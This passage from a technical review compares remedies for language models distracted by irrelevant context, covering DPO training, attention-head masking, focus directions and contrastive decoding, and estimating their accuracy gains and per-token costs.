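Training helped far more. Huang and colleagues built about 1,200 preference pairs from the models' earlier responses, each with a right and a wrong answer to a question with added context. They trained three small models on some of the pairs with DPO and kept the rest for testing. Accuracy with distractors rose from 25.7% to 43.2% for Gemma-2-2B, from 21.2% to 44.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.5% to 68.0% for Phi-3.5-mini. GPT-4o scored 56.8% without this training.

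DPO alone did not help the models that Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained. It may work better here because the right answer is one of a few listed options. The model probably already assigns that option a reasonable probability, so a modest shift in the probabilities can change the answer.

As with fine-tuning on maths problems, it is unclear how far this training carries over to other distractors. The test contexts came from the same kind of search as the training contexts. If versions of the same question appeared in both sets, the models could also have memorised some answers.

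Huang and colleagues argue that the models learned to ignore distractors rather than learning new facts, because between 76% and 82% of the originally wrong answers stayed wrong after training. These figures must refer to the questions without added context, because if 82% of Phi-3.5-mini's wrong answers on the distracted questions had stayed wrong, its accuracy there could have reached only 34%. The figures only partly support the argument, because they also mean that after training the models correctly answered about a fifth of the questions without added context that they had failed before.

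## Changing attention heads and decoding to suppress distracting text

The remaining methods change the model's computation as it runs, either inside its attention heads or when it picks the next token. They leave the prompt and the trained weights unchanged.

### Heads, masks and logits

A model keeps a vector of numbers for every position in the text, which its attention heads update. The scores behind a head's attention weights come from a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k_p at each position p so far. The score of position p is

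s_p = q · k_p / √F

where F is the length of the vectors. Llama-3.1-8B, which most of the studies below use, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. If z_t is the logit of token t, its probability is

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

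Masking a head usually means setting its output to zero. A milder mask only stops the head from attending to certain positions, so it spreads its attention over the others. It is hard to find heads that cause distraction and have few other functions.

### Contextual entrainment

Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named the effect and tested it on short factual prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". They preceded the prompt with a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa), a false statement (bananas are green inside) or a single random word such as "Promotion". In all five models they tested, the word from the context became more likely, even when it was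 random. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

Entrainment alone will rarely change a confident answer. The added words typically had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 before the context raised it 10 to 100 times, so even at the top of both ranges it would reach only about 0.1. Related facts could also help. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but putting a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia first led it to Spanish.

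To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch and learned the settings by gradient descent. They minimized the distracting token's logit relative to the correct token's, with a penalty for each head switched off. For questions about capital cities, they identified 36 heads. Adding a distracting context raised the wrong capital's average logit from 8.75 to 12.99 with those heads on, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with them off.

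However, the correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition, with or without the context and the mask. The distractors had caused almost no wrong answers for the mask to correct. Niu and colleagues don't present the mask as a remedy, but they do show that its side effects are small, with accuracy on spelling correction and translation falling by at most 3 points.

The search also found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company behind a product. That would make the method awkward to deploy, because nobody knows in advance what kind of question the model will get.

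### Heads shared between kinds of facts

Two studies from 2026 looked for attention heads that work across many kinds of facts. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a whole sentence from its context. In a typical prompt, "Paris is part of France." comes before "Which country is Tokyo in?" They ran a separate search for heads to switch off for each of 16 kinds of facts, then selected the heads that at least half of the searches had switched off. The selected heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads.

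Masking the shared heads roughly halved entrainment. Without the mask, the context raised the log-probability of each token in the repeated sentence by 2.02, averaged over six models, which makes a token about 7.5 times as likely. With the mask, the increase was 1.11, which makes a token about three times as likely. The next table gives average accuracy in percent when the models answered freely.

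| Heads masked | No context | With distracting context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random set of the same size | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Set found for that kind of fact | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared set | 75.2 | 64.5 |

On average, the shared mask recovered 23% of the accuracy lost to the distracting context, but it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when that context was absent. Given these averages, the mask raises overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of prompts contain a distractor. With the distracting context, the mask raised accuracy on five of the six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

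The averages combine base models, which lost 14 to 54 points of accuracy when the context was added, with versions trained to follow instructions, which lost at most 9. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost only 5.1 points, and the mask restored 4.5 of them. The base version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 61.5% to 7.8%. The mask restored only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on prompts without context by 8.7 points. Some of the drop caused by the context may not be distraction, since a base model may continue the text instead of answering the question.

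The masks made for each kind of fact almost eliminated entrainment (from 2.02 to 0.05), but they restored less accuracy than the shared mask. They also lowered accuracy by 6.8 points without context, so they probably remove heads that the model needs to recall the fact. Entrainment is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy when judging a mask.

Liu and Chu chose the shared heads using the same 16 kinds of facts on which they tested them, so their results don't show whether the mask works on new kinds. Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, using 19 kinds of word relations, such as capitals, colours and parts of objects, and prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". A set of 80 heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones.

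They then searched on a mixture of all 19 relations. Of the 80 heads in the resulting shared set, 75 also appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets, but 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of them. The average overlap is better evidence, because a single-relation set had about 33 heads in common with the shared set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

Their measure of success is the margin between two logits,

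M = z_correct − z_distractor

Recovery is how much the mask raises the margin divided by how much the distracting sentence lowers it. It was 1.46 for the shared set and 1.40 for the single-relation sets. A value above 1 means that the mask widened the margin beyond its original size, but not that the model answered more questions correctly. Zheng and Shi counted only cases where the distractor had lowered the margin by at least 0.5.

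The shared set also did less damage when there was no distractor, as in Liu and Chu's results. Zheng and Shi suggest that searching on one relation finds heads that help the model recall that kind of fact, whereas searching on many relations tends to find heads that promote copying everywhere. This seems right, and is a reason to search on varied examples.

### Intrusion heads

Entrainment explains why a wrong token gains support, but a distractor can also reduce the support for the right one. Kukreja and colleagues looked for heads involved in this loss. For head h, they averaged the following score over N pairs of prompts with and without an irrelevant prefix:

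score(h) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i × max(0, c_i − d_i)

Here a_i is the share of the head's attention that goes to the prefix. The head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit is c_i without the prefix and d_i with it. If a head gives the prefix 30% of its attention and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the pair adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the contribution rises instead, the pair adds nothing.

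The highest-scoring heads are called intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top twenty is among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities, so copying a distractor and losing support for the answer seem to involve different heads.

Kukreja and colleagues used the milder kind of mask. They chose about ten intrusion heads per model, leaving out those that help retrieve answers from useful context, and blocked the chosen heads' attention from the final position to the context. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the context, masking the context multiplies each remaining weight by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The mask therefore removes what the head copied from the context and strengthens what it copies from the question.

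The heads were found on factual prompts, but the same ten or so also worked on other tasks. On GSM-IC with chain of thought, accuracy with distractors rose from 38% to 51% for Mistral-7B and from 47% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 46% and 71% of the accuracy lost to distractors. The reported average recovery over four tasks is 57%. However, the figure for medical questions is 63% in the main text and 45% in the appendix, and using the lower figure would reduce the average to 52%.

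Results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, are harder to interpret. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, first without the mask and then with it, after the researchers added irrelevant passages.

| Model | Clean | Four added | Six added | Eight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 → 44 | 22 → 56 | 18 → 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 → 42 | 30 → 59 | 24 → 58 |
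| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 → 46 | 26 → 48 | 22 → 52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 → 36 | 22 → 40 | 18 → 38 |

With the mask, every model did better with six irrelevant passages than with four, which should not happen if the mask really fixes distraction. The scores without the mask are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 questions, but several of the masked scores are not. The masked and unmasked scores may come from different sets of questions, in which case the recovered shares are less reliable than they look.

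The mask also had almost no effect on the kind of prompt used to find the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking ten heads raised the correct answer's logit by 0.009 with a short prefix and 0.015 with a long one. By comparison, the sentence "Computers are useful." lowered Berlin's logit by 1.1 in the paper's main example. Small effects could add up over the many tokens of a written solution, but this explanation would need testing.

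When the prefix stated the answer, masking a set of twenty intrusion heads barely lowered the answer's probability. But when one sentence stated the answer and another was irrelevant, blocking attention to both made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models. To avoid this, someone has to mark the irrelevant sentence first, and then deleting it is simpler than masking it. Masking would still have an advantage in a long conversation, since text that is irrelevant to one question may matter for the next.

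Kukreja and colleagues also replaced one layer's entire vector at the final position with the vector from a run on the clean prompt. This recovered 98% of the loss on average, but it requires the clean prompt, as does their replacement of middle-layer attention outputs.

### Focus directions

A different approach is to strengthen attention to the useful text. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions, each with twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered 59.4% correctly, compared with 84.7% when it saw only that document.

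They first found the heads that gave the right document the most attention while the model wrote its answer. They then used their knowledge of which document was right to increase that attention in the top twenty heads, and accuracy rose to 91.6%, above the oracle accuracy. Increasing attention to the right document can therefore make up for the presence of nineteen irrelevant ones, at least when the right document is already known.

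Focus directions are meant to work without that knowledge. For each chosen head, the researchers learned one vector to add to the queries, d_Q, and one to add to the keys, d_K. The attention weights become

W = softmax((Q + αd_Q)(K + αd_K)ᵀ / √F)

where the rows of Q and K are the queries and keys for all positions, softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and α sets the strength. Training adjusted the two vectors to maximise attention to the right document.

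With α = 0.3 and twenty heads, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, recovering 30% of the lost accuracy. These settings were the best of many tried on the test questions, so the result slightly overstates the gain. At α = 1, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

It is worth working out what the vectors can do. For one query q and the key at position p,

(q + αd_Q) · (k_p + αd_K) = q·k_p + αq·d_K + αd_Q·k_p + α²d_Q·d_K

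The terms with d_K are the same for every position, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights. Only αd_Q·k_p matters. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to their position. If the vectors went in before this rotation, d_K could favour some positions over others, but it still couldn't respond to the text there.)

The documents came before the question, so the model computed their keys without seeing the question. Within a single head, the added term can therefore favour documents in general, but it can't favour a document for answering the question. The model wasn't trained to distinguish the right document from others either, since the training prompts contained only the right one.

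The measurements are partly consistent with this. Most of the extra attention came from the attention sink, the first tokens of the prompt, which receive attention that heads don't use elsewhere. Attention to the irrelevant documents did not fall. But in the strongest head, at α = 0.4, attention to the right document rose from 0.21 to 0.40, while the largest amount on any irrelevant document rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. This selectivity may arise because changed heads in earlier layers pass better information to later ones.

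Zhu and colleagues then tried the method on HELMET, a collection of tasks with long prompts. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the best setting raised the average score of each of three instruction-tuned models by less than one point. With 64,000 tokens, every setting lowered Llama's average. They report that 34 of 48 combinations of task and model improved with either a positive or a negative α. Since they tried four settings for each, chance alone could have produced many of these improvements.

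### Contrastive decoding

Decoding is the step that turns logits into a choice of token. A majority vote samples many complete answers, whereas contrastive decoding changes the logits while the model writes a single one. In the general form given by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, the model picks the next token from

softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z⁺ are the logits from a preferred source, z⁻ are those from a source to move away from, and α sets the strength. In context-aware decoding, which dates from 2023, z⁺ comes from the prompt with its context and z⁻ from the question alone. The method was designed for models that ignore new information in favour of what they learned in training.

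Suppose a prompt asks who the mayor of a town is and includes a passage that mentions Lee. The model learned in training to associate the town with Smith. The table gives invented logits for three candidates, with probabilities in brackets.

| Candidate | Question alone | With the passage | Context-aware, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 4.0 (84%) | 4.0 (57%) | 4.0 (12%) |
| Lee | 1.0 (4%) | 3.5 (35%) | 6.0 (87%) |
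| Jones | 2.0 (11%) | 2.0 (8%) | 2.0 (2%) |

The passage raises Lee's logit by 2.5, and context-aware decoding adds another 2.5. This corrects an outdated answer if the passage reports that Lee has just won the election, but it turns a right answer into a wrong one if Lee is the mayor of a different town. Plain context-aware decoding does the same calculation in both cases, so it strengthens whatever the context supports, including distractors.

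Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a version that subtracts the prediction made from an irrelevant passage:

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z comes from the question alone, z⁺ from the question with a relevant passage, and z⁻ from the question with an irrelevant one. They tested the method with α fixed at 1 and with a variable α, which depends on C, the highest token probability without a passage, and C_R, the highest with the relevant passage. If C is larger, α is 1 − C, so the passage gets less weight as C rises. Otherwise, α is C_R.

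The table shows the average accuracy of five large models, the newest of which is Llama-2-70B. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the dataset supplied the relevant passage for each question. For PopQA, the relevant passage was the top result from a search system.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 25.8 | 61.5 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary decoding with passage | 54.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
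| Context-aware decoding | 47.7 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Irrelevant passage subtracted, α = 1 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 37.7 |
| Irrelevant passage subtracted, variable α | 53.1 | 77.3 | 38.2 |

Context-aware decoding did worse than ordinary decoding for every model on every dataset. This is weak evidence against the method, because Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of it. Falcon 40B fell from 72.1% to 20.7% on TriviaQA even though the passages were good, which looks more like a technical fault than a property of the method. Two models also have the same score, 24.51%, which may be a copying error.

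The new method gained between 1 and 2 points on average with either choice of α. Most of the passages were relevant, so these gains are weak evidence about distraction. PopQA comes closest to testing it, because a search system can return the wrong page, and the fixed version gained only 0.1 points there.

A little algebra shows why the method would not be expected to remove a distractor. With α = 1, the logits are

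z + z⁺ − z⁻ = z⁺ + (z − z⁻)

This is ordinary decoding with the passage, plus a correction for the effect of another, irrelevant passage on the model. If that other passage is about gardening and doesn't affect the scores of the candidates for mayor, the correction is zero and Lee keeps the full boost. The method would subtract the boost only if the passage about Lee itself supplied z⁻, which would require knowing that the passage is irrelevant. In line with this, the choice of irrelevant passage made little difference. With Llama-2-70B, using a randomly chosen passage gave scores within about 2 points of the best choice on all three datasets.

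The variable α offers some protection. In the mayor example, the model's confidence is 84% without the passage and 57% with it, so α is about 0.16. Lee's logit then rises only from 1.0 to 1.4, and Smith remains the answer. This works only for questions the model can already answer without the passage, where the passage is least needed.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the correct answer in some passages with a random name and counted that name as correct. Their method beat ordinary decoding on this test by 0.7 points for Llama-2-70B and 2.4 points for Llama-65B. Models score well by following their context, so a model that scores higher could also be more easily distracted. Wang and colleagues list another variant, adaptive contrastive decoding, for noisy contexts.

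The version with an irrelevant passage also takes about three times as long as ordinary decoding, because it needs three sets of logits for each token.

### Access to the model and multi-step problems

Masks and focus directions require access to a model's internal calculations. Contrastive decoding requires less access, but it still uses the logits of all candidate tokens at every step. Developers and users of open models have this access, but people who use a commercial model through a website don't. Researchers also have to search for heads separately in each model, and further training can make the results out of date. Only six of the ten intrusion heads selected in the base Llama-3.1-8B were also selected in its instruction-tuned version.

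In most of these experiments, the model answers with a single fact, often one word long. Masking may affect maths problems differently because nearly every number the model needs is in the prompt. To work out Lucy's bank balance, the model must copy 65, 15 and 4 but leave out her mother's rent of 10. Masking heads that promote any token from the prompt could suppress all four numbers. None of the three entrainment studies tested a mask on word problems with distractors. Running the shared masks on GSM-IC, with and without the added sentences, would show whether they suppress the distractor more than the numbers the solution needs.

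## What each remedy recovers and what it costs

The table compares how much accuracy each remedy recovers, how much it loses on clean inputs, how much work it adds per question and what access it needs. It gives a recovered share only where a study measured all three accuracies needed to calculate it. Changes on clean inputs are in percentage points, and the added work excludes training.

| Remedy | Study and test | Recovered share | Change on clean inputs | Added work per question | Access needed |
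|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Shi and colleagues, GSM-IC | 24% | −1.5 on GSM8K | About 20 tokens | Prompt |
| Distractor exemplar | Shi and colleagues, GSM-IC | 19% | −1.0 on GSM8K | About 80 tokens | Prompt |
| Vote of 20 | Shi and colleagues, GSM-IC | 69% | +1.0 | 19 more solutions | Prompt |
| Instruction to be unbiased | Weston and Sukhbaatar, TriviaQA with opinions | 46% | Not reported | A few tokens | Prompt |
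| Rewriting | Weston and Sukhbaatar, TriviaQA with opinions | 91% | Not reported | One more call | Prompt |
| Rewriting | Yu, Xu and colleagues, TriviaQA with opinions | 110% | −4.5 | One more call | Prompt |
| Fine-tuning on answers from rewriting | Yu, Xu and colleagues, TriviaQA with opinions | 134% | +4.8 | None | Weights |
| Condition checks (I3C) | Wu and colleagues, GSM-IC | Not reported | −3.0 to +7.5 | One call per suspect condition | Prompt |
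| Analysis and deletion (ATF) | Jiang and colleagues, GSMIR | 42% to 85% | Not reported | Two more calls | Prompt |
| Pruning and reordering (COP) | Yan and colleagues, DI-GSM | Not reported | Not reported | Several calls | Prompt |
| Repeated prompt | Leviathan and colleagues, ordinary benchmarks | Not reported | Gains in 47 of 70 tests, no losses | A second copy of the prompt | Prompt |
| Fine-tuning on hard puzzles | Yang, Huang and colleagues, GSM-DC | 91% | +0.3 | None | Weights |
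| Fine-tuning to write graphs (DAGGER) | Al Nazi and colleagues, Bangla maths | 43% and 77% | +1.6 and +6.5 | Running a short program | Weights |
| SFT, then DPO | Zhang, Xu and colleagues, planted tasks | 11% to 64% | −1.3 to +1.0 | None | Weights |
| GRPO with RARE | Lee and colleagues, hard negatives | 72% | Gain reported | None | Weights |
| Mask on shared heads | Liu and Chu, factual questions | 23% | −2.3 | Almost none | Internal calculations |
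| Mask on intrusion heads | Kukreja and colleagues, GSM-IC | 46% and 71% | Not reported | Almost none | Internal calculations |
| Focus directions | Zhu and colleagues, twenty documents | 30% | Not reported | Almost none | Internal calculations |
| Contrastive decoding | Zhao and colleagues, factual questions | Not reported | Not reported | Two more sets of logits per token | Logits |

The two shares above 100% are rough because the TriviaQA questions asked with opinions may differ from those asked without them. ATF's range excludes the prompt that asked for an answer without reasoning.

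I3C helps about as much on ordinary problems as on those with irrelevant information, so its missing share matters less than it seems. When Wu and colleagues added I3C to a prompt with handwritten exemplars, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained an average of 6.5 points on the two GSM-IC sets and 6.6 points on six ordinary sets.

### Why shares from different studies can't be ranked

The share of lost accuracy that a remedy recovers depends on the model, the distractors and the prompt as well as the remedy itself. With chain of thought, distractors lowered accuracy by 22.6 points both for Codex on GSM-IC and for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k on GSMIR. The general instruction recovered 24% of Codex's loss but increased GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's loss, for a recovered share of −51%.

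The baselines also differ. Jiang and colleagues took six of their ten exemplars from GSM-IC, so their chain-of-thought prompt already showed the model how to ignore distractors. The share ATF recovers with that prompt is therefore a gain on top of distractor exemplars, while the share the vote recovers on GSM-IC is measured from a prompt without them.

The figures of 91% for rewriting and 69% for a vote therefore don't establish that rewriting works better than voting. The opinions in Weston and Sukhbaatar's TriviaQA test are unusually easy to remove, and rewriting gained less on GSM-IC.

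Within one study, a ranking is more trustworthy if it holds across prompts. For Codex on GSM-IC, the recovered shares were as follows:

| Prompt | Instruction | Distractor exemplar | Vote of 20 | Vote, measured against voting on clean problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Least-to-most | 19% | 19% | 96% | 74% |
| Python program | 8% | 27% | 71% | 55% |

The last column uses the accuracy of a vote on clean problems instead of the usual oracle accuracy, which removes some of the credit the vote gets for improving arithmetic in general. The vote still recovers at least twice as much as either change to the prompt. Neither the instruction nor the exemplar consistently recovers more than the other.

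### The price of one short problem

Developers usually charge by the token, and output costs several times as much as input. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*. At these rates, solving a thousand similar problems costs, in dollars,

0.002 × (input tokens per problem) + 0.01 × (output tokens per problem)

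This example uses a 250-token problem with a 200-token solution. Based on the published prompts, the instruction takes about 20 tokens, the apple exemplar with its solution about 80, and the request to rewrite a maths problem about 100. The example assumes that the rewrite is as long as the original, because the added headings are about as long as the deleted sentence. Each condition check repeats the problem, adds 40 tokens of wording and produces a 60-token verdict. The final I3C prompt contains every verdict and another 20 tokens of wording.

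| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 250 | 200 | $2.50 |
| Instruction | 1 | 270 | 200 | $2.54 |
| Exemplar | 1 | 330 | 200 | $2.66 |
| Repeated question | 1 | 500 | 200 | $3.00 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 250 | 200 | $3.75 |
| Two condition checks | 3 | 970 | 320 | $5.14 |
| Rewrite | 2 | 600 | 450 | $5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 3 parallel runs | 750 | 600 | $7.50 |
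| Eight condition checks | 9 | 3,070 | 680 | $12.94 |
| Vote of 20 | 20 | 5,000 | 4,000 | $50.00 |

An exemplar with irrelevant information adds even fewer tokens if the prompt already contains an exemplar. Shi and colleagues added only "Liz has 4 peaches" to an existing one, which takes about six tokens.

Two condition checks is about average for the problems that Wu and colleagues used, but those problems are short. Maria's soap problem has roughly 70 tokens, so a 250-token problem in the same style would have three or four times as many conditions and need about eight checks. The model also rereads the whole problem for each check, so the total input for the checks grows with the square of the problem's length. Wu and colleagues write that I3C, unlike a vote, does not prompt the model multiple times, but this is true only of the final solution.

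Most of the price of a vote comes from writing the solutions. Even if the developer charged for reading the prompt only once, 20 samples would still cost $40.50. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, but the discount applies to every method. A buyer could use a stronger model instead. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as Sol, so one answer from Astra costs a fifth as much as a vote of 20 from Sol. It is unknown which would make fewer distraction errors.

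A cheaper model could do the rewriting. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of Sonnet's prices. Using Haiku would cut the cost of the extra call from $3.20 to $0.16 per thousand problems. Leviathan and colleagues also suggest having a smaller model reorder the prompt, although they did not test it. But a smaller model may be worse at deciding which information is relevant, as UL2-20B seems to have been with I3C.

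The price for contrastive decoding is hypothetical because the method needs the logits of every candidate token. The example assumes three runs with 250-token prompts, but the prompt containing only the question would be shorter in practice.

The fine-tuned price is also an estimate. It applies the 50% surcharge from an older OpenAI price list, *Pricing*, in which GPT-4.1 costs $2 for input and $8 for output per million tokens, and fine-tuned versions cost $3 and $12. Training adds $25 per million tokens. At 450 tokens each, PROBLEMATHIC's 1,926 training problems would total about 870,000 tokens, so three passes would cost about $65, or less than seven cents per thousand questions if spread over a million questions.

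OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, who would have to train an open model or use another developer's service. An open model has no surcharge, but whoever runs it pays for the hardware. Fine-tuning can also save money by shortening answers, as it did when Yu, Xu and colleagues trained a model on answers produced by the rewriting method.

Two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to run on the same text. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text, so the 250-token problem could take nearly 340.

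### Long reasoning and long documents

A model that reasons at length may write 3,000 tokens or more per solution, rather than the 200 in the short example. At 3,000 tokens, the price without a remedy is $30.50 per thousand problems, assuming that the developer charges for reasoning as output. If the model doesn't reason at length about what to delete, rewriting still adds only $3.20, or about 10%, compared with 128% in the short example. A vote of 20 still costs 20 times as much as a single answer, or $610.

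Long documents have the opposite effect, because the input then costs more than the output. With a 100,000-token prompt and, again, a 200-token answer, one call to GPT-6.2 Sol costs about $0.20, and 20 separate calls cost $4.04.

Prompt caching can greatly reduce this. The developer stores the processed text after one call and charges less when later calls start with the same text. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store a Sol prompt for 30 minutes, and $0.10 per million each time a later call reuses it. The 20 calls then cost

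- $0.25 to process and store the document,
- $0.19 to reuse it 19 times,
- $0.04 for the 20 answers.

The total is $0.48, or 2.4 times the price of one answer. The first call has to finish processing the document before the others can reuse it.

Rewriting the same document costs $0.32 if the model keeps 10,000 tokens and $0.80 if it keeps 50,000, because the model has to write out everything it keeps and then read it again. Rewriting costs more than the cached vote once the model keeps more than about 23,000 tokens. Repeating the whole prompt costs $0.40.

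The second copy also adds computation for each token the model writes, because the model attends to twice as much text. Leviathan and colleagues suggest avoiding this by keeping only the second copy in memory while the model writes. They also note that repetition may be impossible for very long prompts.

### How common distractors must be

Let g be the accuracy a remedy gains on distracted inputs, l the accuracy it loses on clean ones, and p the share of inputs with a distractor. The overall change is

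pg − (1 − p)l

This is zero when

p = l / (g + l)

For the instruction with chain of thought, this break-even share is 1.5 / (5.4 + 1.5), or about 22%. For the distractor exemplar, it is 1.0 / (4.4 + 1.0), or about 19%.

Both shares are probably too high, because the losses may be noise. The losses were measured on GSM8K, not on the base problems of GSM-IC. Shi and colleagues also tested the instruction on GSM8K with two other prompts, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points with least-to-most prompting and by 1.3 points with Python programs. Across all three prompts, the average gain was 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.4 points on SVAMP. The exemplar's average change on GSM8K is also close to zero.

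If the true loss is zero, the instruction helps no matter how rare distractors are, but if the loss is 3 points, the break-even share rises to 36%. Measuring the loss on the 100 base problems would avoid mixing two problem sets, but a loss of 1.5 points would be hard to detect with so few problems.

If l is real, it would help to apply a remedy only when a prompt seems to contain a distractor. Suppose 10% of prompts contain one, and a check flags 75% of those and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 prompts, the check would flag 75 with a distractor and 90 without, so 45% of the flagged prompts would contain one, well above the instruction's break-even share of 22%. The 75% matches GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's best result in the test by Jiang and colleagues, but the 10% false-alarm rate is a guess.

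For a vote, the price matters more than the loss of accuracy on clean problems. If every problem had a distractor and today's models gained as much as Codex did, the vote would produce 157 more correct answers per thousand problems for an extra $47.50, or about 30 cents per additional correct answer. If only one problem in ten had a distractor, each additional correct answer would cost about $1.90, even counting those gained on clean problems. If every problem had a distractor, the instruction would produce 54 more correct answers per thousand problems for four cents in total.

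### Removing, marking, reordering and learning to ignore

Nearly all of these remedies rely on the model itself to judge which text is irrelevant. They differ in what happens to that text. Rewriting and ATF remove it, I3C marks it, and COP removes it and reorders the rest. A fine-tuned model has to ignore it while answering.

For a method that deletes text, the model's ability to find distractors limits how much accuracy it can recover. Suppose that the model finds a share d of the distractors and deletes them cleanly, and that the ones it misses do as much harm as the rest. Accuracy with the remedy is then

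d × (oracle accuracy) + (1 − d) × (distracted accuracy)

and the recovered share is simply d. ATF fits this fairly well. It identified about 79% of the distractors, which is close to its recovered share for four of the six combinations of model and prompt. The other two shares were lower, so something else must have gone wrong there, such as incomplete deletions or lost facts. Where the formula fits, finding more distractors would help more than deleting them more carefully.

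Training relies partly on the researchers' judgement of relevance, because they know which text they added. After training, the model has to judge new text without that help.

Repeating the prompt, plain context-aware decoding, and voting don't involve explicitly identifying irrelevant information. Voting, however, works only if the model handles the distractor correctly in enough of its samples.

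The distractor exemplar and the instruction rely on the same judgement, which may explain why adding the exemplar to the instruction helped so little with chain of thought. Voting over samples that each start from their own rewrite of the problem might do better. With 20 samples, this would cost $114 per thousand short problems, and it would help only if the rewrites contained different mistakes.
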